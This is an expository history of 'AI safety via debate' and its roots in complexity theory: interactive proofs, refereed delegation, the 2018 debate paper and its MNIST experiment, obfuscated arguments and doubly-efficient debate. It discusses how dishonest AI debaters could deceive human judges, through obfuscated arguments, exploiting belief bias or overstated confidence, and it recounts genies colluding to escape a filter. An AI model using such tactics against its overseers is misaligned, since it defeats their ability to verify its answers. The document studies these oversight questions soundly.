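The false line $8X + 3$ agrees with the true line $7X + 3$ only at $X = 0$. Two different straight lines agree at one point at most, so whichever false line the liar sends, a random draw has at most a 1 in 17 chance of hitting that point. If the draw misses it, the liar must defend a new false claim in the next round. The liar's chance of escaping in at least one of the two rounds is 33 in 289, or about 11 percent. With a prime modulus of about a billion instead of 17, the chance drops to about two in a billion.

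When there are only two variables, the verifier could just add the four numbers itself, but with 30 variables the sum has more than a billion terms. If $g$ is again linear in each variable, the verifier receives 30 short formulas, quickly checks each one, and evaluates $g$ once, while the prover still has to add all the terms.

Theorists turn the switch problem into a sum of this kind by translating logic into arithmetic. "A and B" becomes $A \times B$, and "not A" becomes $1 - A$. A setting that satisfies every rule then adds 1 to the sum and any other adds 0, so the total is the number of working settings. A proof that the total is 0 therefore convinces the sceptic that the answer is "no", without the sceptic having to search all $2^{60}$ settings. Shamir extended this method to statements that alternate between "there is" and "for every", which describe games and therefore all of PSPACE.

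The protocol's main limitation is its last step, in which the verifier has to compute $g(5,3)$ even though only 0 and 1 have any meaning as inputs. The verifier can do this because it has the formula for $g$. Suppose instead that the value of $g$ were a person's opinion of a plan, with $x$ and $y$ standing for whether the plan includes a garden and a garage. The person could judge all four plans but could make no sense of a plan with five gardens and three garages.

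The person's opinion is an oracle, like the random function in Christiano's obstruction to amplification. Theorists say that a proof relativises if it still holds when everyone has access to the same oracle. The midpoint game relativises because the checker only has to settle one step and can ask the oracle any question that comes up in it. Shamir's proof that IP = PSPACE does not relativise, and *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) cites two papers from 1994 for the stronger point that the equation can be false when everyone has access to an oracle.

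### Competing provers and delegated computation

A second prover helps in this situation. Suppose a prover claims that a client would accept all 1,000 clauses of a contract, but the client would object to one. A verifier who asks the client about ten random clauses has a 1 percent chance of finding the bad one. If a rival prover who knows the client's preferences names the bad clause, the verifier can confirm the objection by asking the client one question. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) reports a 2025 proof that no method with a single prover can efficiently check every computation that consults an oracle, because the result may depend on every one of the oracle's answers.

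In 1997, Uriel Feige and Joe Kilian studied how short a contest between two provers could be. Both provers have unlimited computing power and opposite aims, and a polynomial-time verifier hears them both. According to Brown-Cohen and colleagues, Feige and Kilian settled questions in PSPACE in fewer rounds than a single prover is known to need. But their protocols use algebra that does not relativise, so even with two provers they do not carry over to a verifier that relies on someone's opinion.

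Refereed delegation, which Ran Canetti, Ben Riva and Guy Rothblum developed around 2011, lets a client with a weak computer check the results of programs run on cloud servers. The client sends a program to two or more servers, at least one of which is honest, and accepts the answer if they agree. If they disagree, the client asks each server for a short cryptographic fingerprint of the program's memory at the midpoint of the run. It keeps halving the range in this way until it finds the first step where the servers differ, then runs that step itself. For a million steps, this takes about 20 rounds of questions.

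This closely resembles the midpoint game, but the players are real machines, and the honest server needs to do little more than run the program and keep records. The method fails if all the servers give the same wrong answer. It also assumes that nobody can find two different memory contents with the same fingerprint.

Shamir's theorem places no limit on the prover's computation, which may take exponential time even to prove a true claim, making it impractical as a service. Goldwasser, Yael Kalai and Rothblum therefore designed what are now called doubly-efficient proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does much less work than the computation itself. For example, multiplying two 1,000-by-1,000 tables of numbers by the usual method takes a billion multiplications, but the tables contain only two million numbers. In their scheme, the verifier's work grows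 roughly in proportion to the size of the tables.

Omer Reingold and his co-authors later achieved the best known results for computations with limited memory. Kilian and Micali had separately developed methods that protect only against cheats with limited computing power. Chen and colleagues say that descendants of these methods are already widely used.

Researchers did all this work to classify problems, protect secrets, or decide whether to trust a hired computer. None of their theorems is about a human judge or an AI system's values. Each assumes that somebody has defined the right answer mathematically in advance and that the verifier applies its rule without mistakes. Neither assumption holds when a tired person reads an argument about economic policy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues, and Chen and colleagues, wrote their papers largely to relax the requirement of a precise definition.

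### What Christiano and Irving demonstrably knew

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proves its theorem about debate in two sentences, the first of which relies on Theorem 8.9 of Sipser's textbook on the theory of computation. Theorem 8.9 concerns formulas that alternate between "there is" and "for every", which is the game form of PSPACE. The paper also matches debate to one definition of PSPACE, polynomial-length games, and amplification to another, polynomial-depth recursion. So by May 2018 they knew the central fact about alternation, if only from a textbook. The paper does not cite Chandra and colleagues, or any work on interactive proofs, competing provers or delegated computation.

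They may still have known of these ideas. Sipser's book also covers interactive proofs and IP = PSPACE, and Christiano almost certainly met them during his doctorate under Vazirani. But this is an inference from his training, and it does not show that he had interactive proofs in mind when he worked on debate. There is even less evidence from before 2018 that they knew of Feige and Kilian's games, refereed delegation or doubly-efficient proofs. By November 2023 Irving had co-authored a paper that discusses Feige and Kilian, Shamir and the doubly-efficient proofs at some length, but this shows only what he knew five years later.

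Irving was comfortable with complexity theory. In the Future of Life Institute interview *AI Alignment through Debate with Geoffrey Irving* (2019), he described a trial debate between people about whether quantum computers can solve every problem in NP. But when he explained how he arrived at the idea of debate, he talked about amplification, his conversations with Christiano and the success of AlphaGo, and did not mention any theorems.

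Older blog posts complicate Christiano's case. *What can you do with an Unfriendly AI?*, a LessWrong post from 2010 that appears to be his, imagines a hostile genie in a bottle. A filter checks the genie's messages and lets out a single bit, which shows whether the genie has produced a valid proof of some theorem. The owner frees genies that succeed and destroys those that fail. The owner puts each question to a new genie, first asking whether there is a proof of a given length, then whether there is one that begins with 0, and so on, bit by bit. The owner can then reconstruct a whole proof that no genie has chosen.

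This setup is NP with a powerful and malicious prover. The author called the basic step a "standard trick" and noted that other ideas from complexity theory, related to a result about puzzles with exactly one solution, would cut the questions to about 80 for a proof a trillion symbols long. He later added that the scheme did not work at all, crediting objections by Wei Dai and another reader. Commenters had suggested that a genie might stay silent and accept destruction to help the others escape. The complexity theory is sound, but the assumption about the genies' motives is flawed. If the post is Christiano's, he was applying the theory of checking to dangerous AI on a rationalist forum eight years before the debate paper.

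*Delegating to a mixed crowd*, a post from Christiano's AI control blog that Arbital hosts in an undated copy, comes closer to competing provers. In its scenario, Christiano has ten programs, of which perhaps one or two are helpful and the rest may be malicious. Any program can propose an action, and any other can challenge it. The two then argue, Christiano decides between them, and the loser gives the winner points. Like refereed delegation, the post assumes that at least one party is honest, but it cites no work on refereed delegation or any other part of complexity theory.

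It also leaves out how to run the argument, which the theorists had worked out in detail. Christiano wrote that he would have to settle extremely frequent and complicated disputes between extremely smart parties in almost no time. He suggested that the programs could bet points on what he would believe after hearing their arguments, so that he could attend only to serious disagreements. He guessed that the scheme would work if and only if "the arguments worked".

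## AI safety via debate, 2018

Christiano's post on the mixed crowd of programs did not give rules for arguing. In May 2018 he, Geoffrey Irving and Dario Amodei, all at OpenAI, proposed a set of rules for training AI systems through debate. Two agents argue in front of a human judge, and each learns from its wins and losses, much as a Go program learns by playing itself.

### The debate game

Both agents see a question, and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed number, and the judge picks the agent that said the truest and most useful things. The game is zero-sum. After training, a user can skip the debate and take an agent's first answer, because the agent should have learned not to open with a bad answer that would lose.

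Irving and colleagues illustrated the game with a debate about where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. The judge leans towards Bali because it sounds warmer. Alice points out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time, and the judge leans back towards Alaska. Bob replies that an express service takes only two weeks. The exchange ends when one agent has no reply left that it expects to change the judge's mind. The judge should not stop it sooner, since each reply so far has overturned what seemed obvious before it.

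If Alice dropped Alaska and suggested Hawaii, as a friend might, she would lose the debate even if Hawaii is the best choice, because Bob has already beaten her original answer. This harsh rule keeps debates short. If every statement has ten sensible replies, six statements allow a million different debates, and the judge reads only one. The full reason for an answer may depend on all of them. But if two strong opponents each chose the replies that hurt the other most, and the answer survived, the judge has evidence about the debates they didn't choose. Similarly, a beginner can watch one game between two Go professionals and guess from the score who is stronger, without understanding the moves.

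An agent can also win by refuting just one of its opponent's points. Human debating competitions, by contrast, penalise speakers who leave a point unanswered. Irving and colleagues worried that judges would find their rule unnatural and keep believing an emotionally convincing point after a weaker one had been refuted. The rule also works poorly when a case rests on several pieces of weak evidence. They suggested that agents state how confident they are in each point, so that an opponent can attack a weak point only if it is overstated. Even then, an honest agent with ten points will probably overstate a few by accident, and its opponent can search for those.

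The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." Irving and colleagues hoped that, if this is true, two agents playing as well as possible would both be honest, training could find this way of playing, and the agents would be about as capable as ones trained with no safety measures. They regarded the claim as something to test in each setting. Christiano discussed debate on the 80,000 Hours podcast (2018) that October, and the producers warned in the show notes that nobody knew whether honesty was the best strategy.

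### From supervised learning to PSPACE

To find out how much a weak judge could gain from debate, Irving and colleagues replaced the human judge with a polynomial-time program $H$. $H$ reads a question $q$ and anything the agents have said, then returns true or false. The agents have unlimited computing power.

They then compared ways of training an AI system with classes of problems. They compared supervised learning, in which a person shows the system what to do, such as how to pick up a block, to P. They compared reinforcement learning from human judgement, in which a person can't do the task but can recognise success, as with a robot doing a backflip, to NP. When a person can neither do the task nor recognise a flaw in an answer, a second agent can point out the flaw. Its criticism may also be flawed, and so on.

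Each extra step adds a turn to a game. With the puzzle of 60 switches and a list of rules, the steps look like this:

| Statements | Question that the game settles | Formula | Class | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Does this setting satisfy the rules? | $H(q)$ | P | Supervised learning |
| 1 | Is there a setting that does? | $\exists x.\,H(q,x)$ | NP | Reinforcement learning |
| 2 | Can Alice set her switches so that the rules hold however Bob sets his? | $\exists x\,\forall y.\,H(q,x,y)$ | $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ | Two-round games |
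| Polynomially many | The same, with the players alternating for as long as the puzzle requires | $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\cdots H(q,x_0,\dots)$ | PSPACE | Games of variable length |

The symbol $\exists$ means "there is" and marks Alice's choices, and $\forall$ means "for every" and marks Bob's. $\Sigma_2\mathrm{P}$ is the second level of the polynomial hierarchy.

Their Theorem 1 covers the last row. For any problem in PSPACE, one can choose a polynomial-time judge so that perfect play in a debate of polynomial length gives the right answer. The proof goes as follows:

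1. Take a yes-or-no problem in PSPACE and a question $q$. By the theorem in Sipser's textbook, there is a polynomial-time $H$ and a number of turns $n$ such that the answer is "yes" exactly when $\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\cdots\exists x_{n-1}.\,H(q,x_0,\dots,x_{n-1})$ is true.
2. Alice argues for "yes" and chooses the values marked $\exists$. Bob argues for "no" and chooses the rest.
3. If the formula is true, Alice has an opening that she can still win from whatever Bob replies, and the same holds at each of her later turns. If it is false, Bob has a winning reply to every opening.
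4. With perfect play, the winner's answer is therefore correct, and the judge runs $H$ only once, at the end.

In the theorem, the judge $H$ is chosen to suit the problem and never makes a mistake. Developers who use debate have to start with human judges, who may suit the problem badly. Irving and colleagues called their complexity arguments "analogies only" and did not expect practical learning algorithms to solve all of PSPACE. They drew the more limited lesson that weak supervision need not by itself cap what a system can learn to do, in which case the limits would come from the models and the training.

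### A debate over a sum

The sum of $g(x,y) = 1 + 2x + y + 3xy$ over inputs of 0 and 1 shows how little the judge has to do. The true total is 13, but Alice claims 14. She must split her total between the two values of $x$, and says the terms with $x=0$ add up to 3 and the terms with $x=1$ add up to 11. The judge checks that 3 and 11 make 14.

Bob knows that the terms with $x=1$ add up to 10, so he disputes Alice's claim of 11. Alice then splits 11 into $g(1,0)=3$ and $g(1,1)=8$, and Bob disputes the second number. The judge works out $g(1,1) = 1 + 2 + 1 + 3 = 7$, and Alice loses. If she had instead put the extra 1 in the $x=0$ half and claimed 4 and 10, Bob would have disputed the 4. As in Ann and Ben's game, if a total is false, at least one of its halves is also false, so Bob always has a half to dispute.

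The judge added two pairs of numbers and evaluated $g$ once. With 30 variables the judge would do 30 additions and still evaluate $g$ only once. Irving and colleagues used the same method to count prime numbers. Alice states how many primes there are in a range and in its first half, Bob picks a half whose count is wrong, and they repeat this until the judge has to test whether a single number is prime.

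Unlike the verifier in the sum-check protocol, the judge evaluates $g$ only at 0 and 1, so a person's opinion could replace the formula. But the method needs Bob, who has to know the true sums. If Alice puts her whole error into one term out of $2^{30}$ and Bob guesses which half to dispute each time, he finds the bad term about once in a billion debates.

Irving illustrated this weakness to the Future of Life Institute with the claim that there are no black swans. If exactly one exists in the world, the correct reply is to point to it. An opponent too weak to find it will lose to a false claim, and the judge will never learn that the claim was false.

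### Six pixels of a handwritten digit

The only machine learning experiment in the paper uses MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. Irving and colleagues trained a small neural network to recognise a digit from six of its bright pixels, chosen at random, and it was right 59.4 percent of the time. A second network, given four pixels, was right 48.2 percent of the time. These weak classifiers served as the judges without further training.

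Two debaters saw the whole image. One had to argue for the true digit and the other for a false digit that it named at the start. They took turns revealing one bright pixel each until the judge had four or six. The winner was the debater whose digit the judge then rated more likely. A search program, rather than a trained network, chose each pixel after simulating 10,000 continuations of the game. It could consult the judge in every one, so the results come close to showing perfect play.

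| Pixels shown | Judge alone, random pixels | Debate, liar free to change its story | Debate, liar committed to one digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 48.2% | 59.7% | 85.2% |
| 6 | 59.4% | 74.4% | 88.9% |

The debate figures give the share of images on which the honest player won, averaged over who moved first. So that choosing between two digits instead of ten would not inflate the scores, the researchers played each image against all nine possible lies and counted it as a win for the liar if any of them worked. If every game had shown the same random pixels, this test would have given the same score as asking the judge to choose among all ten digits.

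The honest player did better when it moved second. With four pixels and a liar that could change its claim, it won 68.4 percent of the time moving second and 51.0 percent moving first. Successful lies mostly passed off other digits as an 8 or a 9. The researchers suspected that this was because players could reveal only bright pixels. An honest player therefore could not rule out an 8 by revealing a dark spot where an 8 would have ink.

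Irving and colleagues chose in advance which player would be honest so that they could measure whether honesty wins. If the honest player beats every liar, an agent that is free to choose should learn to be honest. By the same reasoning, an agent that plays to win would have reason to learn to lie on the 11.1 percent of images where some lie beat the honest player in six-pixel debates. The experiment also involved no training, so it could not show whether agents would learn to play honestly.

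In the experiment, the lying agent could reveal only real pixels, so it could mislead the judge only by choosing which ones to show. An agent that argues in words can state falsehoods about anything, including things the judge cannot look up. No person served as a judge. The experiment supports a narrow version of the central claim, for a judge that sees a small amount of evidence, all of it true.

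### Debates between people

The OpenAI team built a website where people could try a harder version. Two players see a photograph of a cat or a dog, and the judge does not. The players can say anything and draw rectangles, and each may reveal one pixel per debate. If Alice claims that a certain pixel is green and Bob thinks she is lying, he can reveal it and win. If he does not reveal it, he is in effect admitting that she is right.

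In Irving and colleagues' example, the picture shows a cat. Alice says that the centre of a small rectangle is the cat's green eye. Bob, who has to argue for a dog, says that it is a blade of grass. Alice answers that if it were grass, the top or bottom of the rectangle would also be green. Bob has to lie about those pixels too, and eventually they reach one that he can't explain away. The central claim relies on this mechanism, in which a lie has to fit the facts around it and each new question forces the liar to invent another detail. In OpenAI's announcement, Irving and colleagues reported that the honest player tended to win their informal games, though they usually limited how fast the judge could ask for information, to give the liar a fair chance.

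Irving argued the honest side in the trial debate about quantum computers, and he told the Future of Life Institute that the judge had slightly misunderstood how he framed the question. The judge said little during the debate, so nobody corrected the misunderstanding, and Irving's case seemed harder than it was. He concluded that judges should probably interact more with the debaters, though this would also give a dishonest debater more information about how to manipulate them.

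The paper's longer discussion of human judges is less reassuring than the games. People tend to accept an argument if they already believe its conclusion, which psychologists call belief bias. If Alice opens with a falsehood that the judge believes, Bob may be unable to change the judge's mind in a few sentences. Irving and colleagues suggested majority votes among judges, training, better instructions, and finding out which questions people judge badly. They expected debate to work with good enough judges, but left open whether people are good enough.

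Irving and colleagues also imagined a debate over a proof thousands of pages long, in mathematics the judge has never studied. Alice says the first mistake is in a particular lemma, and Bob says the lemma follows from an earlier theorem. The debaters narrow the dispute until the judge has to check one inference about "forgetful functors" without knowing what those are. Someone with basic mathematics might manage this by checking only the inference's form. The researchers admitted that the example would probably leave readers uneasy, since a judge who doesn't understand the words may miss a trick that depends on their meaning.

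Training could fail even with a perfect judge. Two agents might learn to be honest and then forget how to expose lies because neither was telling any. One could go back to lying and win for a while. The researchers knew of no theory that rules out such cycles, although self-play had mostly worked well in practice.

### How debate resembles amplification

In a debate, one agent answers questions, as the trained model does in amplification. The judge plays the role of the person who combines the subanswers, and the opposing agent chooses the subquestions. The opposing agent has learned to ask whatever will expose a mistake, rather than to imitate the questions a person would ask.

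Amplification would find the sum of $g$ by asking for the sums of the two halves, and then for the two values in each half, so its tree of questions covers all four values. The debate went down one branch of that tree. Irving told the Future of Life Institute that one branch can be enough because a strong opponent will go straight for a wrong subanswer. Amplification is reliable if every subanswer is correct, so if the opponent finds no wrong ones, the judge can believe the whole tree.

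Because debate and amplification each match a definition of PSPACE, Irving and colleagues expected the two to have similar power in theory, though debates can be shorter. To find the best of a thousand holiday destinations by comparing pairs, an amplified team needs about ten layers, since $2^{10}$ is 1,024. A debate needs two statements, in which Alice names a destination and Bob names a better one if there is one.

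A person may also fail to think of the question that matters. Irving gave the example of a team that assesses a job applicant by splitting the decision into parts. The team members don't mean to be racist, but none of them asks whether the applicant's name influenced the assessment, so the bias passes unnoticed from one part to the next. A debater looking for a flaw could point it out. Irving thought this made debate easier for people than amplification. He also said that Christiano and Andreas Stuhlmüller, who worked on splitting questions at Ought, tended to reason about method first. They would begin a question about holidays with how to choose one, while Irving preferred to start with specific destinations, such as Bali or Alaska.

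The comparison suggested changes to both methods. Researchers could train amplification's question-splitter as an adversary, which would give it the same advantage as the opponent in a debate. They could also train debaters partly on statements written by people, which would bring debate closer to amplification. Irving later hired Beth Barnes to run OpenAI's experiments on debate between people. She also explained debate to newcomers by relating it to amplification, as in her 2021 conversation with Filan.

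### How Irving arrived at debate

"AI safety via debate" states that "we found debate while trying to better understand amplification". Irving told the Future of Life Institute that he had been thinking about what to do when people can't understand an AI system's answer. One could train a second model to explain the answer, but its explanation might be just as hard to follow, and one would then need a third model to explain that. He saw no end to this and thought it was ridiculous to keep adding layers.

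AlphaGo changed Irving's mind. If the second model looks for flaws in the answer, and the third looks for flaws in the second's criticisms, their outputs can be turns in a two-player zero-sum game instead of separate layers, and machine learning was already good at such games. Irving had also worried that amplification would waste so much effort on splitting questions that less safe methods would overtake it. AlphaGo had become strong by searching through a tree, so he became less worried that a tree of arguments would be too inefficient to train on.

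He described a program that searches during training to improve what it learns from. This fits AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind published in October 2017, better than the first AlphaGo. If he meant AlphaGo Zero, the idea probably took shape in the months before "AI safety via debate" came out. The three authors also thank participants in a January 2018 retreat on AI strategy, run by the Future of Humanity Institute, for useful discussions, and single out the philosopher David Manley. Among the others they thank are machine learning researchers who commented on early versions or helped to design experiments. They also thank Julia Galef, a writer known among rationalists, for conversations about belief bias, but they thank nobody for help with complexity theory.

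"AI safety via debate" cites 33 works. Seven are about how people's beliefs distort their reasoning, and only one, Sipser's textbook, is on complexity theory. The paper cites Bostrom twice and Yudkowsky once. For amplification it cites the OpenAI paper of October 2018, so the reference list must have been updated after debate first came out in May. In May, a reader who wanted to know more about amplification would have had to turn to Christiano's blog, which the paper does not cite.

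### Christiano's advisor games

In *Advisor games*, Christiano had already described a game very similar to debate. He wanted to define precisely when people can understand an AI system's decisions, and proposed that a vision program is understandable if it can convince a blind person that it is right. In the game, two advisors each recommend a decision to a human judge, who does not know which advisor is friendly and which is hostile. The advisors can criticize each other's recommendations, and the friendly one succeeds if the judge does well whatever the hostile one tries. For tasks that people can already do, Christiano suggested weakening the judge, for example by having them close their eyes during a vision task.

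The post has no date, but it probably came before the debate paper because it refers to "AI control", the name of the blog that the 2016 paper cites. An earlier essay, *Of arguments and wagers* (paulfchristiano, 2020), was written in 2014, according to Christiano. In it, Alice and Bob disagree about the minimum wage in front of Judy, who has less time and knowledge than either. Christiano looks for a way to combine argument with betting so that she can still reach a sound view.

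The blogs had already proposed two opponents with a weaker judge between them, and an experiment in which the judge can't see the picture. Christiano expected researchers to build the hostile advisor by hand, not through self-play, and to use it to attack a proposed system. Irving seems to have added self-play, where one model takes both sides and each side improves because the other does.

In *Advisor games*, Christiano noticed that if the friendly advisor runs a correct algorithm, the judge can win by resolving any disagreement about its output. The judge does this by narrowing the dispute to one step, essentially as in refereed delegation. The advisors fingerprint memory with Merkle trees, which make it easy to check any one part of the data later. Christiano cited no one, so he may have learned the method elsewhere or worked it out himself.

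Christiano called the trick a glaring flaw in his game. The judge learns only that the advisor ran the algorithm correctly, not whether the algorithm deserves trust, which the game was meant to establish. "AI safety via debate" recommends almost the same trick for debating long simulations, by repeatedly halving them. The trick is more useful there because the steps at the bottom of the tree are the judge's own judgements, so an agent that wins has shown what the judge would conclude from all of them. Christiano's complaint still applies when the disputed step belongs to a program that the judge has no reason to trust.

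### What complexity theory contributed

There is a fair case that theory shaped debate itself. In ordinary argument, people change their minds and good speakers answer every objection, but in "AI safety via debate" an agent may not switch answers and can win on a single point. Irving and colleagues defended the second rule by arguing that without it a short debate could not stand in for a large tree. Their experiment gives some support to the case for theory's influence. They wrote that forcing the liar to name its digit in advance reflected the theoretical reason short debates are powerful, since it leaves fewer arguments to cover. With four pixels, that rule raised the honest player's share of wins from 59.7 to 85.2 percent. The two definitions of PSPACE also led them to match the parts of debate with those of amplification and to propose swapping them.

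But Go teaches the same lesson about one path through a tree, and Irving remembered Go. This may be why it is hard to settle whether debate came from Go or from complexity theory. Alternation is a theory of games with two perfect players, so starting from Go or from Sipser's chapter on games would lead to much the same rules. OpenAI's announcement explains all of debate without complexity theory. In AXRP's *Preparing for Debate AI with Geoffrey Irving* (2022), Irving broadly defined debate as the idea of having models critique themselves, a definition that doesn't depend on any theorem.

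Theorem 1 is the paper's best reason to think that a judge could supervise agents far more capable than the judge. Without it, the paper would still have the game, the experiment, most of the concerns and the claim that lying is hard, but it would not explain how much that difficulty could help a judge under ideal conditions. Complexity theory supplied an argument for debate and sharpened some of its rules, but the main parts of the game came from Christiano's posts and from self-play.

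"AI safety via debate" does not describe debate as an interactive proof, although its theorem concerns PSPACE, the class of problems that interactive proofs can solve (IP = PSPACE). It is hard to tell who first described debate that way. Irving's 2023 paper with Brown-Cohen and Piliouras discusses the two together, but someone may have made the comparison earlier, since it would occur to most people who have studied complexity theory.

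Compared with an interactive proof, the 2018 game mainly lacks randomness. Irving and colleagues found that their method of halving a simulation breaks down when the simulation includes random events. Alice can choose events that each look plausible but together form an almost impossible sequence. The researchers left this problem open.

In a debate over the average height of everyone in the world, the debaters would have to keep halving the population, which takes about 33 rounds for eight billion people. Irving told the Future of Life Institute how a random choice would shorten the debate. Alice states an average, the judge picks one person at random, and Alice loses points according to the square of the difference between her figure and that person's height. If half of all people were 1.5 metres tall and half 1.7, she would lose 0.01 points on average by claiming 1.6 and 0.02 by claiming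 1.7. She loses the fewest points on average by stating the true average, so she has no reason to state any other figure, and the debate takes about two steps.

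## Complexity theory applied to debate since 2020

Beth Barnes ran debates at OpenAI in which people argued for right and wrong answers to physics problems, in front of judges who found the problems hard. These debates exposed a weakness that was not apparent from the 2018 theorem, and most theoretical work on debate since then has tried to fix it.

### A flaw that neither debater can find

Barnes and Christiano's *Debate update* lists the ordinary tricks by which dishonest debaters won at first, and the rule the team added against each. Some debaters dodged questions, so both sides had to state explicit claims, and the next round had to be about one of these. Others used a vague word and later chose whichever meaning suited them, so the team added cross-examination. The system saves a copy of a debater when it makes a statement, and the opponent can question the copy, which has no access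 to the later debate. Debaters who kept returning to the same point had to give up part of their score to choose the next topic. Debaters also had to give probabilities, which the team scored for accuracy. Without that rule, a liar who claims 99.99 percent certainty wins 98 debates out of 100 against an honest opponent who says 98 percent.

The team found no debate rule that prevented obfuscated arguments. An obfuscated argument is a false argument split into so many steps that neither debater can locate the faulty one, even when both know the conclusion is wrong.

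Barnes and Christiano illustrated this with RSA-2048, a 617-digit number from a public factoring challenge. Computers can quickly prove that it has smaller factors without finding them. The honest debater claims that it has factors and gives such a proof. The liar claims that it has none, picks a number $X$ such that a factor seems equally likely to lie on either side of it, and argues that there is no factor below $X$ and none above it. One of these claims must be false, but the honest debater could say which only by making substantial progress towards factoring the number. The liar can reply that the honest debater's proof also has a mistake somewhere.

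A judge might see through this example by learning that factoring is much harder than checking the proof, so that a failure to find the liar's mistake means little. The physics debates offered no such clue. Barnes and Christiano gave a general recipe for building these arguments, which is easiest to follow in logic. Suppose the liar must defend a false claim $F$. The liar picks a statement $A$ whose truth neither debater knows, and argues that $A$ is true and that $A$ implies $F$. Exactly one of these two steps is false, the second if $A$ is true and the first if it is not. The liar can split both steps again in a similar way with new statements. After 20 rounds the argument has about a million steps, only one of them false, and an opponent who guesses at every split will reach it about once in a million debates.

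To the judge, this looks much like an honest debate. One side says that a long argument probably holds, and the other says that it probably contains a mistake. Honest arguments about the physics problems were long too. One had about 30 steps, with less than half of it written out. The two sides sometimes disagreed only about whether a final step was certain or 96 percent likely, and judges often had to be at least 99 percent confident to side with the honest debater.

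Theorem 1 of the 2018 paper does not cover this problem because it gives the debaters unlimited computing power. Such a debater would factor RSA-2048 and name the false step. Irving and others had known for years that debate might fail when perfect play is too hard to compute, but the experiments showed that people could easily produce such cases on ordinary questions.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that if the debaters work in polynomial time, "we can only trust conclusions in MA", a much weaker result than PSPACE. MA is the class of problems for which a verifier who can toss coins can check a written proof in polynomial time. In effect, a judge can trust only arguments that the debaters could have written out in full. Barnes and Christiano described two kinds of argument that a judge could still trust. One is small enough for someone to find a single flaw by searching. The other is robust,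 meaning that its conclusion holds unless the argument has many flaws. Later formal work has largely made these two cases precise.

### Hubinger's list of complexity classes

The assumption of perfect play had already spread from the 2018 paper to the forums. Evan Hubinger was then a research fellow at MIRI. In May 2020 Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, compared amplification, debate and other proposals by how safe they might be and how well they could compete with less careful methods. He then wrote two forum posts that borrowed the 2018 paper's method of asking which problems a proposal could solve under perfect play. In *Alignment proposals and complexity classes* he set out to catalogue the answers, and supplied several new proofs himself. *Weak HCH accesses EXP* raised some of his earlier results to a larger class and gave this list:

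| Class | Problems in it | Proposals |
|---|---|---|
| P | A computer can solve them in polynomial time | Imitating a person |
| PSPACE | A computer can solve them with polynomial memory | Debate |
| EXP | A computer can solve them in exponential time | Market making, two forms of amplification, recursive reward modelling |
| NEXP | Each "yes" has a proof that a computer can check in exponential time | Debate with cross-examination |

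In market making, Hubinger's own proposal, one model predicts what a person will finally believe and another looks for arguments that would change the prediction. In recursive reward modelling, AI assistants help people to judge other AI systems. As in the 2018 debate paper, the analysis treats the person as a polynomial-time program and assumes that the models play perfectly.

Barnes and Christiano contributed the entry for cross-examination, a rule they had introduced to stop people being vague. It matches a 1990 theorem by László Babai, Lance Fortnow and Carsten Lund that a verifier who questions two provers separately can check any claim in NEXP, much as a detective learns more from two suspects in separate rooms.

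Hubinger wrote his proofs in the form of academic theory but published them on a forum, where he discussed them with readers. He told one commenter that he had assumed whatever the proofs needed, and that they were something like analogies. One worry in the discussion was that reaching a large complexity class might even be a bad sign. A real model cannot play a game perfectly if perfect play would solve impossibly hard problems, so a proof about perfect play may have little to do with the model that training produces. Obfuscated arguments provided a concrete example of this problem a few months later.

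### Writing the whole argument down

In a 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate, Brown-Cohen and colleagues considered arguments small enough to search. They required the honest debater to succeed in polynomial time, even against a dishonest debater with unlimited computing power, and the judge to do far less work than the honest debater. Irving, by then at Google DeepMind, was a co-author.

In their model the debaters carry out a procedure of $T$ steps, such as a written plan for reviewing a legal contract. Some steps depend on human judgements, such as whether a clause is fair, which the model represents as questions to an oracle. In training, the debaters would answer these questions from what they have learned about people, so only the judge's own questions would take human time.

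In the simplest version, Alice writes out all $T$ steps with their results, and Bob names one that he thinks is wrong. The judge checks only that step. With cross-examination, the debaters' work grows roughly as $T\log T$ and the judge's as $\log T$, while the number of questions people must answer does not depend on $T$. Alice cannot hide a flaw from an honest Bob, because he has time to repeat every step she wrote. To prove in this way that RSA-2048 has no factors, Alice would have to write out the search for them, which no computer could finish.

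People disagree with one another, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also let the oracle answer at random, with some probability of "yes" for each question. This brought back the problem with random events that the 2018 paper had left open. In the new protocol Alice no longer picks the events. She states a probability for each event, and the two debaters choose the outcome together:

1. Alice says that an event has a 30 percent chance.
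2. Each debater gives a number between 0 and 1 without seeing the other's. Say they give 0.80 and 0.45.
3. They add the numbers and drop the whole part, which leaves 0.25.
4. Since 0.25 is below 0.30, the event happens.

If Bob draws his number at random, the result is random whatever Alice does. She can still lie about the 30 percent, but then Bob stops the debate and the judge asks people about that one event. In the paper's example, a researcher wants to know whether caffeine helps students learn, and Alice leaves out a study, saying that 75 percent of people would find a serious flaw in it. If Bob objects, human raters look at the study, and Alice wins if the share who find a serious flaw is close enough to 75 percent.

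Small lies could still add up. If Alice misstates each of a thousand probabilities by a tenth of a percentage point, the probability of the final answer might shift by a full percentage point, or by much more in a procedure where the errors all matter. The theorem therefore assumes that if every probability changes by at most $\delta$, the probability of the final answer changes by less than $K\delta$, where $K$ does not grow with the length of the procedure. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$ but not with the procedure's length. With $K=1$, the published protocol requires roughly 20 million judgements of the disputed step. The proof needs only some fixed number, and a careful design might need far fewer, but the theorem does not show that a handful is enough.

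The method also gives up the main attraction of the 2018 game, in which a debate could follow one branch of an argument far too large to write down. Brown-Cohen and colleagues acknowledged that very capable systems may reach conclusions through computations that have no transcript a person could check. They asked whether an intermediate model could cover such cases while leaving the honest side with an efficient strategy. In the Alignment Forum post *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, Brown-Cohen (2024) explained the model and its connection to Barnes and Christiano's problem.

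### Letting the honest debater be unsure

Barnes and Christiano had noticed that an honest debater facing an obfuscated argument can say only that each step has a small chance of being wrong, and this answer lost the debate under the rules of the time. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) presents a game in which the honest debater wins by giving that answer.

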